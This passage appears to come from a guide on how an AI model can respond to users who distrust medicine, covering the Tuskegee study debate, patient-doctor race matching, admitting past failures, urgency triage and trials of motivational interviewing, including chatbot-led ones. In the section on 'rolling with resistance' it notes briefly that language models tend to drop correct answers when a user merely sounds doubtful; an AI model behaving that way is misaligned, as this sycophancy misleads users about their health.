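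The subscales are too unreliable to sort individuals this way. In the UK survey, the lack-of-support subscale had a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent answers are, of only 0.49. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7. *The potential mediating role of depression on medical mistrust* reports that answers to the 12 statements fell into two groups, trust and mistrust, instead of three, and that the whole scale had an alpha of only 0.62. The scale is useful for comparing groups of people, but an assistant shouldn't give it to one worried user and act on the score.

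It would also miss the parent's distrust in the example, because its statements are about how medicine treats the respondent's ethnic group. Someone who rejects every health agency in the country can still score low. The newer Medical Mistrust Multiformat Scale is a better fit. According to *Predictors of Medical Mistrust Among Surrogate Decision-Makers of Patients in the ICU*, the scale's six questions include whether medical authorities are honest, how often they make mistakes, and whether they care more about money than about people. Evidence that answers one of these doubts may not answer another. The parent has complained only of dishonesty, so a list of the agencies' scientific achievements would not address the complaint. The woman thinks her doctors are both careless and greedy, so showing that nobody paid them to prescribe the drug would not account for the two years in which they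 got her pain wrong.

People with high mistrust tend to put off care. Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, cite a survey of 600 African-American men recruited in barber shops, in which mistrust was the strongest measured predictor of delay. More mistrustful men had two to three times the odds of having put off a routine check-up or a blood pressure or cholesterol test. They also cite a study of HIV-positive Black men, 63% of whom held a conspiracy belief, for example that the federal government had introduced HIV into the Black population. Men with such beliefs were less likely to keep to their treatment. Neither study can show that mistrust caused these behaviors, since a man whose doctor treats him badly may both trust doctors less and avoid them.

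### The dispute over Tuskegee

The best-known attempt to overcome this problem uses a historical event. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 600 poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, roughly two-thirds of whom had syphilis, to observe what the disease does without treatment. The doctors told the men they had "bad blood", let them believe they were getting treatment, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. An Associated Press reporter exposed the study in 1972.

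Alsan and Wanamaker reasoned that the news would have most affected people who resembled the victims. They therefore made three comparisons at once: Black men aged 45 to 74 with white men or Black women of the same age, the years before 1972 with the years after, and places near Tuskegee with places further away. This method subtracts any change in Black men's health that was the same across the country, and any decline in health care that affected everybody in Alabama. It leaves any extra change among older Black men that grows with closeness to Tuskegee.

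Alsan and Wanamaker found that for each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, older Black men had 1.29 fewer outpatient contacts with doctors a year relative to white men, and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women, a drop of 20–30%. They also went into hospital less often but stayed longer, which is consistent with arriving sicker. Their death rate rose by about 3.5% relative to white men and 7% relative to Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker estimated that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the gap with white men in 1980.

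The New York Times' *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (2016), a column by Aaron Carroll, raises three objections. A circle around Tuskegee covers most of the Deep South, where Black patients could have fared worse for many reasons. Carroll also found it hard to believe that Black men didn't share their fears with Black women, who showed no such effect. Finally, men may have seen doctors less because the medical system turned them away.

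The comparison with Black women answers much of the point about geography, because a region that treated Black patients badly in general should have harmed the women too. Alsan and Wanamaker also looked at the South alone and accounted for local unemployment and imprisonment, and their results held. When they repeated the analysis with other places at the centre, Tuskegee gave a larger effect than 92% to 98% of them. Their evidence is weakest on trust, because it comes from a 1998 survey that cannot show whether trust near Tuskegee fell in 1972 or had always been low.

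*The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a later reanalysis published in *Econ Journal Watch*, goes further, arguing that the methods were faulty and that the data give no credible evidence of a rise in Black men's deaths. Because this is still disputed, an assistant should not tell a user as settled fact that the scandal shortened Black men's lives by 1.4 years.

It is also unclear how much of today's mistrust comes from Tuskegee. For *The legacy of Tuskegee and trust in medical care* (2005), Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist surveyed 277 African-American and 101 white adults in Baltimore by telephone. The Black respondents trusted medical care less, but they knew no more about Tuskegee than the white respondents did, and knowing about it did not predict mistrust. Brandon and colleagues concluded that broader history and personal experience were more likely causes. Their survey was small, and Alsan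 and Wanamaker dismiss it as methodologically flawed, citing a published reply by Robert White. But both results could be right, since Alsan and Wanamaker's concerns older men in the 1970s and the Baltimore survey covers one city a generation later.

Susan Reverby, a historian and leading scholar of the Tuskegee study, told Carroll that people often use its name as a metaphor for structural racism. Alice Dreger, another historian Carroll consulted, said that African-Americans who distrust health care can see plenty of reasons around them without looking back 40 years. A user who brings up Tuskegee may therefore be talking about an appointment last month, and the assistant can find out by asking what has happened to them.

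### Why a user's identity is a poor guide

Research on groups can lead an assistant to guess what an individual user distrusts. For example, when a user mentions being Black, the assistant might open with a paragraph on the Tuskegee syphilis study, even though the user only wanted to know whether a blood pressure tablet causes dizziness.

Even when an assistant is right that a user distrusts doctors, it can easily be wrong about why. In *Medical Mistrust on Prostate Cancer Screening*, an interview study, 90% of the African Americans traced their mistrust to the history of unfair treatment in the United States, and Tuskegee still mattered a lot to them. About 80% of the Caribbean immigrants also spoke of history, but they stressed that doctors never treat Black people well. Among African immigrants, 80% distrusted Western medicine as a product of colonialism, and they tended to link their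 distrust less to personal experience. Answers also vary a lot between surveys. Three-quarters of the Black parents in the UK survey said that health professionals don't take their group's complaints seriously, but only about a quarter of participants said so in *Understanding Black Women’s Lived Experiences of Medical Mistrust and Trust*, which asked about reproductive care.

Politics is no better as a shortcut, given how far the parties' views of the CDC have shifted since 2021.

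A related idea is that people will listen to somebody who shares their background. Alsan, Garrick and Graziani tested this with Black men in Oakland, California, in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019). They recruited 1,374 men, mostly in barber shops, and offered them a free health check at a temporary clinic, $50 for coming and a free ride. About half came, and 637 completed the study. A tablet randomly assigned each man to one of 14 male doctors, six Black and eight non-Black, and showed him the doctor's photograph. He chose his tests on the tablet, then met the doctor and could change his mind.

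Before the meeting, men whose photograph showed a Black doctor chose about as many tests as the others. After the meeting, men with a Black doctor took up 18 percentage points more of the four screening tests on offer. The gap was widest for tests that needed blood, at 26 points for cholesterol and 20 for diabetes, and was 10 points for the flu vaccine. The non-Black doctors persuaded some men to have their blood pressure taken, but had almost no effect on the tests that needed blood.

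City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, attacked the experiment. It objected that 14 doctors were too few, that the patients were poorer and less educated than most Black men, and that without a proper group of non-Black patients nobody can tell whether the six Black doctors were simply more persuasive. The randomisation does make it likely that these six doctors achieved more with these men. When Alsan and colleagues also tried all 3,003 ways of labelling six of the 14 doctors as Black, under 4% produced a result as large as theirs for the four screening tests. But City Journal is right about the missing comparison. Twelve non-Black men who came by accident chose fewer blood tests and injections with the Black doctors, but that is only weak evidence that those doctors weren't more persuasive in general. City Journal also has a point about the estimate that Black doctors could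 close 19% of the racial gap in men's deaths from heart disease, because it assumes that patients go on to follow treatment the study never observed.

Other research on matching patients and doctors by race is mixed. *Patient-provider race-concordance* reviewed 27 studies, of which nine found better outcomes for minority patients, eight found no link and ten had mixed results.

The experiment provides little evidence about mistrust. Men who came to the clinic were no less mistrustful than those who stayed away, so mistrust may keep fewer people from care when it is free and includes transport. The advantage of a Black doctor grew by about 5 points for each step on a three-step mistrust scale, but the margin of error includes zero. The advantage was larger among the 50 men who said they would "not at all" trust doctors to decide for them. Only about one man in twelve gave that answer, which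 is another reason not to assume that a user feels the same way.

An assistant has no race, and giving it a persona that claimed one would deceive the user. The more useful finding is that the men's choices diverged only after they had talked to a doctor. Alsan and colleagues think communication explains the difference, and men with Black doctors seemed more likely to bring up other health problems, though the estimate is imprecise. If a user would prefer a doctor from their own background, the assistant can help them look for one.

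### Admitting a documented failure

The user's complaint may turn out to be right, or mostly right. One of the African-American men in the prostate interviews said that doctors at Tuskegee had injected 40 Black men with syphilis. The doctors did not give anyone syphilis; the study included hundreds of men who already had it. But an assistant that labelled the man's account "misinformation" would make a worse mistake than his, because the true story supports nearly everything he wanted to say. White (2005), in *Misinformation and misbeliefs in the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis fuel mistrust*, argues that such errors feed mistrust. That is a reason to correct them, but only after acknowledging what is true in the account.

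A precise admission says who did what. For Tuskegee, the assistant might say, "The US Public Health Service watched hundreds of Black men with syphilis for forty years, deceived them about their treatment, and kept effective treatment from them." It should not add that no man ever received penicillin, because White (2020), in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, points to published tables that list some who did. White also notes that state and county health authorities supported the study. These details don't excuse anybody, but they matter because an exaggerated admission is inaccurate and a distrustful user may well check it.

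The assistant then has to consider how much the failure shows about the user's current concern. In the Tuskegee study, a federal health agency deceived patients for decades. A user who cites it has good reason to ask, before joining a trial, who oversees it and what they would be consenting to. But the study doesn't show that a particular tablet is harmful. For the tablet to be harmful, somebody would have to be hiding the harm now, and the assistant can ask who. In the case of the MMR vaccine, researchers and health services in many countries would all have to be hiding the same harm.

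Opioid marketing is closer to the woman's complaint about money. In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty in a US federal court to misbranding the painkiller OxyContin, which its staff had promoted as less addictive than other painkillers. If a surgeon offers the woman an opioid, the case is directly relevant, and she should ask how long she needs the drug and how to stop. The case is weak evidence about a blood thinner from another company and no evidence about whether she has a clot.

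The assistant should treat her own history with the same care. It can't confirm that history, but it can say, "If your doctors put it down to stress for two years, they missed something serious." Her history shows that her doctors can be badly wrong about pain, where the diagnosis depends partly on believing the patient. But doctors usually confirm a clot in the leg with an ultrasound scan, and the image doesn't depend on whether they believe her. She can ask for the report and have another doctor read it.

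Fear can also contain a true criticism. One man in Oakland refused the flu vaccine out of "fear of being experimented on", and Alsan and colleagues note that he was in fact in an experiment. An assistant on the lookout for conspiracy theories could easily have told him he was wrong. It would have done better to agree that he was in a study, then explain that the researchers were testing how men choose their care and that the vaccine was an ordinary one.

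### Whether admissions feed distrust

A public-health official might object that this approach concedes too much, because a parent who hears "yes, an official misled the public" may remember only that. The official might think it safer for the assistant to discuss only the vaccine's benefits.

Experiments with Covid vaccines give this objection some support. Petersen, Bor and colleagues, in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, found that being open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it, though it also increased trust. The research included more than 13,000 Danes and Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

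A British trial from April 2021 was more encouraging. According to The Communication Initiative, a network for health and development communicators, 2,928 adults each read one of three messages about Covid vaccines. One was a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service's website. Another, written by the researchers, was a balanced version that gave benefits and risks, disclosed what was uncertain and addressed likely misunderstandings in advance. Harvard School of Public Health reports that readers found the balanced version no less trustworthy, and that people who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy.

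Saying too little also has drawbacks. Wegwarth and colleagues surveyed 763 Germans who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. Of these, 34.7% said that what politicians and scientists had told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and 11.8% said it had made them more open to vaccines. Among those who had become more sceptical, 91.3% had found the official messages incomprehensible and 61.1% thought that information was missing. Above all, people missed detailed figures on side effects.

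People gave these explanations themselves, up to two years later, and someone who already disliked the vaccine may have found it natural to blame the messages. The same survey also gives little support to the idea that openness alone wins people over. Asked which of four messages was most trustworthy, 28.3% chose one that gave benefits and harms in absolute numbers, and 29.0% chose one that said only that the vaccine was 90% effective. The least popular message, at 19.1%, gave the benefit as a percentage reduction, which made it look large, and the harms in absolute numbers, which made them look small.

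All of this research concerns the risks of a new vaccine. None of it tested what happens when somebody admits an agency's past misconduct, as the assistant would be doing here. There is some reason to expect that admission to do less harm. Participants in Petersen and colleagues' experiments may have been learning of the drawbacks for the first time, whereas the parent already had the grievance about Covid. Agreeing with an accurate version of it tells the parent nothing new, and denying it would give them another reason for distrust. This argument doesn't extend to scandals the user never mentioned, and the assistant doesn't need to bring those up.

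Even if silence did get more children vaccinated, it would leave parents with a false picture, and they would hardly have decided for themselves. This also applies to MMR's real side effects. The vaccine causes a fever-related seizure in roughly one in 3,000 to 4,000 young children. These seizures are frightening but rarely do lasting harm, and a parent who asks about risks should hear about them from the assistant before reading about them on a hostile website.

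### When to state the danger first

Asking the user what happened and conceding what is true take time. Whether the user has that time depends on how soon serious harm could occur and whether later care could undo it.

| Situation | How soon serious harm could come | Whether later care could undo it | How the assistant should begin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest pain now, and the user refuses to go to hospital | Minutes to hours | Often not | Tell the user to call emergency services, and leave everything else until later |
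| User has stopped a blood thinner for a recent clot | Days | Not always, because a clot in the lungs can kill | State the danger in the first sentence, then ask why they stopped |
| Unvaccinated child met somebody with measles yesterday | One to two weeks | There is no cure, but vaccination within 72 hours of contact may prevent the illness | Give the deadline in the first sentence |
| User is refusing treatment for a slow-growing cancer that their doctor says now needs it | Weeks to months | Usually at first, less so later | Say early on that waiting has a limit, then explore |
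| Parent declines MMR, with no outbreak or known contact | Unpredictable, perhaps never | The child can have the vaccine later, unless measles comes first | Explore first |
| User doubts a statin meant to prevent a first heart attack | Years | The user can start later, but a heart attack may do permanent damage | Explore first |

A decision can be reversible even when the harm it causes is not, and the two are easy to confuse. The woman can change her mind this afternoon, but that won't undo the harm if a clot has reached her lungs by then. Joe Riley did accept leukaemia treatment after first refusing it, but by then he was too frail to continue.

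The parent's place in the table depends on facts missing from the message. One of the assistant's first questions should be whether there are any measles cases nearby, because it would be a mistake to explore at leisure if there is measles at the girl's school. The assistant also shouldn't treat every refusal as an emergency, because it would end up lecturing again.

Sometimes the assistant can't tell how urgent a message is. A user who writes "I've stopped my tablets because doctors lie" could mean vitamin D or a drug that prevents seizures. The assistant should ask which tablets. The user may never reply, so the assistant should also warn in the same message that stopping insulin, a blood thinner, or medicine for seizures or the heart can be dangerous within days.

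The woman has already named her medicine, so the reply can be direct: "A clot in the leg can grow or travel to the lungs once you stop the blood thinner, so please call the clinic that prescribed it, or a pharmacist, today. If you have chest pain, feel faint or find it hard to breathe, call emergency services now. You knew something was wrong when your doctors told you it was stress, and I'd like to understand why you stopped." This reply puts her safety first and leaves the remark about money for later.

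The assistant shouldn't simply tell her to take the next pill, because the right dose after a gap depends on the drug and how long she had been taking it, and she may have had a medical reason to stop. Blood thinners often make periods heavier, which could be hard to bear with endometriosis. If she stopped because of bleeding, the prescriber needs to know today and may be able to treat the bleeding or change the drug.

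## Opening the conversation with motivational interviewing

When a message doesn't describe an emergency, an assistant has time to find out what the user thinks before explaining anything. One of the best-studied ways to do this in conversations about vaccines is *motivational interviewing* (MI), a counselling method that uses questions and reflective listening to draw out a person's own reasons for change. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it for people with alcohol and drug problems. Clinicians later used it to help patients stop smoking, eat better and exercise more, and since about 2010 they have used it to talk to new parents about vaccines.

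### How the method works

Miller and Rollnick observe that many people who put off a change are ambivalent, seeing reasons both for and against it. If a counsellor argues for the change, the client is left to argue against it and may talk themselves further into staying as they are. Miller and Rollnick call the counsellor's urge to put people right the "righting reflex". In motivational interviewing, the client makes the case for change, and the counsellor listens for statements that favour it, called *change talk*.

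In the conference presentation *L'entrevue motivationnelle*, Gagneur (2017) quotes the definition of motivational interviewing (MI) from the third edition of Miller and Rollnick's book: a collaborative, goal-oriented style of communication that strengthens a person's motivation by exploring their own reasons for change. "Goal-oriented" means that the counsellor has an outcome in mind. *Communicating with parents about vaccination*, a framework for health professionals, describes the style as guiding rather than directing. An assistant that uses MI shouldn't pretend that it is only listening, though whether it should guide a user towards a vaccine at all is a separate question.

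Miller and Rollnick call the attitude behind the method its spirit. *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* (Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues, 2018) lists its four parts as partnership, acceptance, compassion and evocation. Partnership means that the parent's knowledge of the girl counts alongside the assistant's knowledge of the research. Acceptance means respecting the parent's right to decide, even when the assistant disagrees with the decision. Compassion means putting the family's welfare ahead of a vaccination target. Evocation means looking for reasons the parent already has before supplying new ones.

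A conversation goes through four overlapping processes. *Engaging* means building enough trust for the person to talk openly. *Focusing* means agreeing on a subject, which matters here because the parent could easily spend an hour on Covid. *Evoking* means drawing out the person's own reasons for change, and *planning* means working out when and how to act on them. People tend to disengage when planning starts too early, as when an assistant answers the parent's first message with "please book an appointment" before the parent has agreed to talk.

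Most of the conversation uses four basic skills. An *open question*, such as "What have you read about MMR?", invites more than a yes or no. An *affirmation* recognises something the person has done well or is trying to do, and it has to be true. "You want to get this right for her" is probably safe, but "You've clearly done your research" praises a judgement that the assistant has reason to doubt. A *reflection* restates what the person said or meant, without endorsing it. A *summary* combines several reflections so the person can check whether the assistant has understood.

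Good reflections usually go a little beyond the speaker's words. If the parent writes "they lied", replying "You think they lied" adds nothing. The assistant could instead reply "You don't know whose word to take now", which is a guess at how the experience has affected the parent. If the guess is wrong, the parent will probably correct it, and the assistant learns something without asking another question. Miller and Rollnick advise counsellors to offer more reflections than questions, because a string of questions starts to feel like an interrogation.

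MI also has a procedure for giving information, which Miller and Rollnick call elicit–provide–elicit. The counsellor asks what the person already knows, offers a small amount of information with their permission, and then asks what they make of it. The assistant asks first to learn which version of the autism claim the parent has heard, because different versions need different answers. Asking permission gives the parent less reason to hear the explanation as a lecture. The assistant needs the closing question to find out whether the explanation addressed the parent's worry.

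Gagneur's interviewers in Quebec adapted the order to the parents' position. They asked opposed or undecided parents about their fears, addressed those, and asked whether they saw any advantages in vaccination before discussing the diseases. They congratulated parents who already meant to vaccinate and asked about practical obstacles. The interviewers aimed to move each mother one stage forward, which might still leave her well short of deciding to vaccinate (Gagneur, Quach and colleagues, 2019, *Promoting vaccination in the province of Québec*). By that standard, a first conversation with the parent in the example would succeed if "my daughter isn't getting it" became "I'm still thinking about it."

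### The first three replies to the parent

The assistant could first reply, "It sounds as though Covid left you unsure whom to believe, and now you have to decide about your daughter's MMR vaccine. You can weigh this for yourself, but large studies have looked for a link between MMR and autism and haven't found one. I can go through them with you if you like. How old is she, and do you know of any measles nearby? I'd also like to hear what happened during Covid that made you feel lied to."

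The sentence about autism comes earlier than an MI trainer would probably want. A counsellor can listen for ten minutes and correct the claim later, but this parent may read one reply and leave. If that reply offered only sympathy and a friendly question, the parent could easily mistake it for agreement, as Cheng and colleagues' participants often did with neutral answers. One sentence is enough to prevent this, and the full explanation can wait until the parent wants it. The sentence also stays fairly close to the method, because Miller and Rollnick count reminding people that they are free to disagree as one way of asking permission.

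Suppose the parent answers that the girl is two and there is no measles nearby. The parent adds that officials said the Covid vaccine would stop people catching the virus, and then everybody in the family caught it anyway. In its second reply, the assistant could say, "Some officials did say in 2021 that vaccinated people wouldn't catch Covid, and they were wrong. After that, a confident promise from an agency may make you more wary. What have you read about MMR and autism, and how convincing did you find it?"

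Only the first sentence of that reply needs checking against the record. Asking how convincing the material was makes it easier for the parent to admit any doubts about it.

Suppose the parent describes a post by another mother, whose son stopped talking a few weeks after his MMR shot, and adds, "I don't know. I don't want her getting measles either." The third reply could be: "A story like that would frighten most parents. You're worried the vaccine could hurt her, and you don't want her to catch measles. What worries you most about measles? If it would help, I can explain how researchers checked whether the vaccine causes what that mother described, and you can tell me whether it makes sense to you."

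The remark about measles is change talk, and an assistant preparing to rebut the other mother's story would probably miss it. The reflection joins the parent's two worries with "and" because "but" would cancel the first. It puts measles last because people tend to carry on from what they heard last. If the parent then says what is frightening about measles, they will have made the case for the vaccine themselves.

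Every reflection in these replies has a near neighbour that would count as agreement.

| What the parent wrote | Reflection | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agencies lied about Covid | "You feel they lied to you." | "They lied to you, and you won't let it happen again." |
| "I've read that MMR causes autism" | "What you've read has made you worry about autism." | "You've found out about the autism risk." |
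| Another mother's son stopped talking after the shot | "You read about a boy who stopped talking, and it scared you." | "You've seen what the vaccine did to that boy." |
| "My daughter isn't getting it" | "As things stand, you've decided against it." | "You've made the decision that's right for her." |

The top row is the hardest to get right, because a trained counsellor might well say the sentence in the right-hand column. Miller and Rollnick encourage counsellors to drop openings such as "it sounds like", which can become a tic, and to state the reflection directly. A counsellor's tone of voice makes it clear whose opinion it is, but on a screen "They lied to you" is the assistant's own claim, and the parent can send it to a friend as such. An assistant should therefore keep some words that mark the view as the parent's, even if they sound a little stiff.

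Counsellors who use MI also "roll with resistance", meaning they don't argue when a client objects. This is risky for a language model because models already tend to abandon correct answers when a user merely sounds doubtful. An assistant can decline to argue with the parent about autism and still give the same answer if the parent asks again.

### What happened when people did the interviewing

Arnaud Gagneur, a paediatrician in Sherbrooke, Quebec, and his colleagues began testing MI on a maternity ward in 2010. A research assistant talked to each mother for about 20 minutes, a day or two after the birth and two months before the baby's first vaccines. The study, which was not randomised, compared 1,140 infants whose mothers had the interview with 1,249 whose mothers had not been approached. In 2014 and 2015 the team ran a larger trial at four hospitals, randomly assigning 2,695 parents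 to the interview or to the usual leaflet.

The larger trial produced a randomised comparison and a before-and-after comparison of 1,223 parents in the interview group. Gagneur, Battista and colleagues (2019) report the before-and-after results in *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards*. The share of parents who said they would certainly vaccinate at two months rose from 78% before the interview to 90% afterwards, and their average score on a 100-point scale of vaccine hesitancy fell from 27 to 16. The leaflet group did not fill in a second questionnaire, because earlier research suggested that a leaflet would not change parents' attitudes. These figures therefore can't show how much the answers would have changed without MI, and parents who have just spent 20 minutes with a friendly interviewer may give the answer they think the interviewer wants.

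The randomised result concerns vaccinations. Gagneur presented it for two of the four hospitals, with 629 infants in the interview group and 627 in the leaflet group. The table shows it alongside the earlier, non-randomised study.

| Age of infant | Up to date in the non-randomised study: interview / not approached | Up to date in the randomised trial: interview / leaflet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 91.3% / 88.1% | 88.7% / 83.7% |
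| 5 months | 83.2% / 78.3% | 83.6% / 81.3% |
| 7 months | 75.9% / 68.6% | 80.0% / 73.8% |

At seven months, the gap between the randomised groups was 6.2 percentage points. With groups of this size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 11 points. The smaller gap at five months may be due to chance, since it would be strange for the effect to fade and then return. The effect is most likely modest and the measurements noisy. If it is about 6 points, one more infant is up to date at seven months for every 16 interviews, which take a little over five hours in total. That is a lot of time for a hospital to find, but an assistant could easily provide it.

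The non-randomised study also supports the interview, though fewer of the interviewed mothers already had children. This imbalance should have made the interview look more effective than it was, because in the study's own analysis infants with siblings were 11% less likely to be up to date with their vaccines at seven months. Gagneur and colleagues argue the opposite, that the imbalance hid part of the effect, because mothers who already have a child are keener to vaccinate. After adjustment for this imbalance and other differences, infants in the interview group were still 8% more likely to be up to date.

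The French trial shows why the missing questionnaire in Quebec matters. In *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews*, Verger, Cogordan and colleagues (2023) report a trial run in Marseille and Toulon between November 2021 and April 2022. They randomly assigned 733 mothers to either a midwife's interview of 10 to 30 minutes or a four-page leaflet, and both groups answered the same questions before and after. Hesitancy fell by 11.4 points out of 100 in the interview group and by 5.5 points in the leaflet group. In the team's model, the interview's net effect was 5.8 points, about half the drop that a before-and-after study with no comparison group would have measured. The Quebec figures may be inflated in the same way.

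Mothers' intention to vaccinate rose by a net 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. The effect on hesitancy was largest among the most hesitant mothers, at 9.9 points, and too small to distinguish from chance among those who had hardly been hesitant. This is encouraging for the parent in the example. However, 53 women had declined to join because vaccination didn't interest them, and they may have included some of the firmest refusers. Of the interviewed mothers, 96% said the midwife had respected their views.

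Ramalli, Cogordan and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained impact of motivational interviewing on reducing vaccine hesitancy among postpartum mothers*, followed up the same women about seven months later. Hesitancy had fallen 8.4 points from its starting level in the interview group and 4.1 points in the leaflet group, a gap of 4.3 points. The paper's headline figure is 10.1 points, after a statistical correction for the women who didn't reply. Only 407 of the original 733 did. A correction that more than doubles an effect depends heavily on its assumptions, so the uncorrected gap is the safer figure. Neither French paper measured vaccinations. Eleven childhood vaccines are compulsory for nursery and school in France, and so many children get them anyway that a trial of this size could not have detected a difference.

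These trials compare MI with a leaflet or with nothing, so they can't show whether MI works better than other sympathetic ways of talking. *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* made that comparison in Romania. It divided 30 general practitioners into an untrained group, a group trained in MI and a group trained to show empathy and then refute the patient's mistaken belief. The doctors then talked to 334 patients who were hesitant about the flu or HPV vaccine (HPV is a virus that causes cervical cancer). Attitudes improved more among patients of the doctors trained to refute, but more of the MI doctors' patients booked a vaccination. With so few doctors in each group, a few persuasive doctors could have produced either result. Still, the difference between attitudes and bookings is a reason not to judge a method only by what people say about vaccines afterwards.

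### Why the largest trial found no effect

The largest test of MI for vaccination took place at ten US Veterans Health Administration facilities between February 2022 and May 2023. In *A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Vaccination Communication Educational Intervention*, Seal, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) randomly chose five facilities to offer staff MI training on Covid vaccines, while the other five carried on as usual. Records of 338,718 patients showed that 38.9% at the training facilities and 34.4% at the others had a Covid vaccine over the year. But the training facilities also had a higher vaccination rate the year before, and after adjustment the odds ratio was 1.16 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.50). That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the effect was not statistically significant. The trial found no significant effect on flu vaccination either.

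The interval is wide for such a large trial because the team randomised only ten facilities. Applied to the comparison group's 34.4%, it runs from a fall of roughly 3 percentage points to a rise of nearly 10. The 6-point gain in Quebec is well within that range. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the programme worked, but it doesn't rule out a useful effect.

The training is probably the main reason for the weak result. Staff volunteered for a single online session of between 10 minutes and two hours, and few came to the optional monthly practice. The French midwives had five and a half hours of online lessons, a two-and-a-half-day workshop and a month of practice, with feedback on recordings of their interviews. Seal and colleagues trained 1,575 people, including schedulers, and never measured whether they changed how they talked to patients. Most of the patients in the analysis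 may never have had an MI conversation. If one in ten did (an invented figure), and their uptake rose by 6 points as a result, the average would have risen by 0.6 points, too little for this trial to detect.

Training with more support has raised vaccine uptake elsewhere. Gilkey (2022) reports a trial that offered 267 US clinics in-person coaching on improving vaccination rates, remote communication training, both or neither. A year later, the share of 11- and 12-year-olds who had started HPV vaccination was 3.8 percentage points higher in clinics that got both than in clinics that got neither. With coaching alone, the difference was 1.5 points.

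Seal and colleagues also suggest timing as an explanation. When their trial began, 78% of the patients had completed their first course of Covid vaccines, and the rest had gone without for more than a year. MI works by resolving ambivalence, and many of the unvaccinated may no longer have been ambivalent. That could well explain why the training did not significantly increase completion of a first course in this group (odds ratio 0.94). The explanation is less convincing for the much larger group who had already accepted the vaccine and needed only a booster. They had shown no settled objection, yet the training did not significantly increase booster uptake either (odds ratio 1.10).

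MI may do little for adults deciding about their own Covid vaccine. The evidence that it changes uptake comes mostly from mothers of newborns, many of whom had not yet thought much about vaccination. An assistant would avoid the problem of attendance, because a developer can put the same instructions into every conversation, though the model may follow them badly. Timing would still be a problem, because some users will write to the assistant only after they have made up their minds.

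### Announcing that a vaccine is due

Many paediatricians raise vaccines in a way that is almost the opposite of motivational interviewing. They use a *presumptive* opening, which announces what will happen, as in "She's due for her MMR today." A *participatory* opening asks the parent, as in "What would you like to do about vaccines?" Douglas Opel and colleagues filmed 111 check-ups in the Seattle area and reported in 2013 that 26% of parents resisted after a presumptive opening, compared with 83% after a participatory one. However, the clinicians chose how to begin, and may have kept the participatory opening for parents they expected to object.

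Noel Brewer and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising 30 clinics in North Carolina. They reported in 2017 that the share of 11- and 12-year-olds who got a first dose of the HPV vaccine rose about 5 percentage points more in clinics where staff were trained to announce the vaccine than in untrained clinics. Training staff to hold open-ended conversations made no clear difference. The conversation training was not a full course in MI, but the result is a reason to doubt that a gentle, open beginning is always best. Most parents have no strong objection to vaccines, and asking how they feel may suggest that they should object.

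The two approaches can work in sequence. *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake* (Opel, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) combines them for paediatric practices. The clinician announces the vaccine and turns to MI only if the parent hesitates. The parent in the example has already hesitated, so an announcement such as "Your daughter is due for her MMR" would come too late and sound as though the assistant hadn't read the message.

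An announcement also works partly because the vaccine is ready in the next room, so going along is easiest for the parent. An assistant doesn't have this advantage, but it still shouldn't raise doubts the user doesn't have. If somebody asks what will happen at their baby's twelve-month check-up, the assistant can say that in the United States the first MMR dose is due between 12 and 15 months, without asking how they feel about the vaccine.

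### When software does the interviewing

Two randomised trials have tested MI delivered by software, both in combination with other components. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, 2025) tested a chatbot called Auricle with 177 adults in Hong Kong who had either refused Covid vaccines or accepted them only because a government, school or employer required it. For five weeks, 91 people spent about an hour a week on an online lesson and a conversation with Auricle, which followed a structured MI dialogue. The other 86 got weekly WhatsApp messages with links to government websites. Both groups took quizzes.

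The trial's main outcome was vaccine hesitancy, and the two groups did not differ significantly on it at any point. Right after the five weeks, the Auricle group rated their readiness to be vaccinated at 4.5 out of 10, compared with 3.1 in the other group, and their trust in the government's vaccine information at 56 out of 100, compared with 44. Both differences were medium-sized (Cohen's *d* slightly above 0.5) but only just significant, and neither was significant three months later. According to the paper, the analysis also removed the "30% top outliers" of the outcomes. If that phrase means what it appears to mean, this is a lot of data to discard from such a small trial.

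Comparing the whole package with links to official pages is useful to a health department, but it can't show what MI contributed, because the Auricle group also had better-presented lessons and an agent to talk to. One participant complained that the conversations were long and repetitive. Auricle's scripted dialogue is far less capable than a current language model, so its weak results are little evidence of how such a model would perform.

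The other trial comes much closer to the parent's case. *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* reports an online trial of 180 American parents who were hesitant about MMR, run in August and September 2025. Half read four panels of information about the vaccine, with a timer to stop them skipping ahead, and then had an MI conversation led by a language model. The rest had panels and a chat in the same format about car-seat safety. Afterwards, the MMR group's intention to vaccinate was about one point higher on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.34). An exploratory follow-up with 66 people found a similar difference.

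That is a large shift for such a short exercise. The comparison group also chatted with the bot, about car seats, so the effect is unlikely to have come merely from time with a friendly chatbot. But that group heard nothing about measles or vaccines, so the four panels alone, without the interview, could have produced all of the gain. Parents in the MMR group could also guess what the researchers hoped to see, while those in the car-seat group hardly could. The study also measured intention to vaccinate rather than actual vaccination.

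To find out what MI adds, researchers would need the same model to give two groups of parents the same facts about MMR. With one group, the model would ask questions and reflect back what parents said. With the other, it would only explain. The researchers would then look up which children got the vaccine. Neither of these trials did this.

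## Correcting a false claim without provoking backlash

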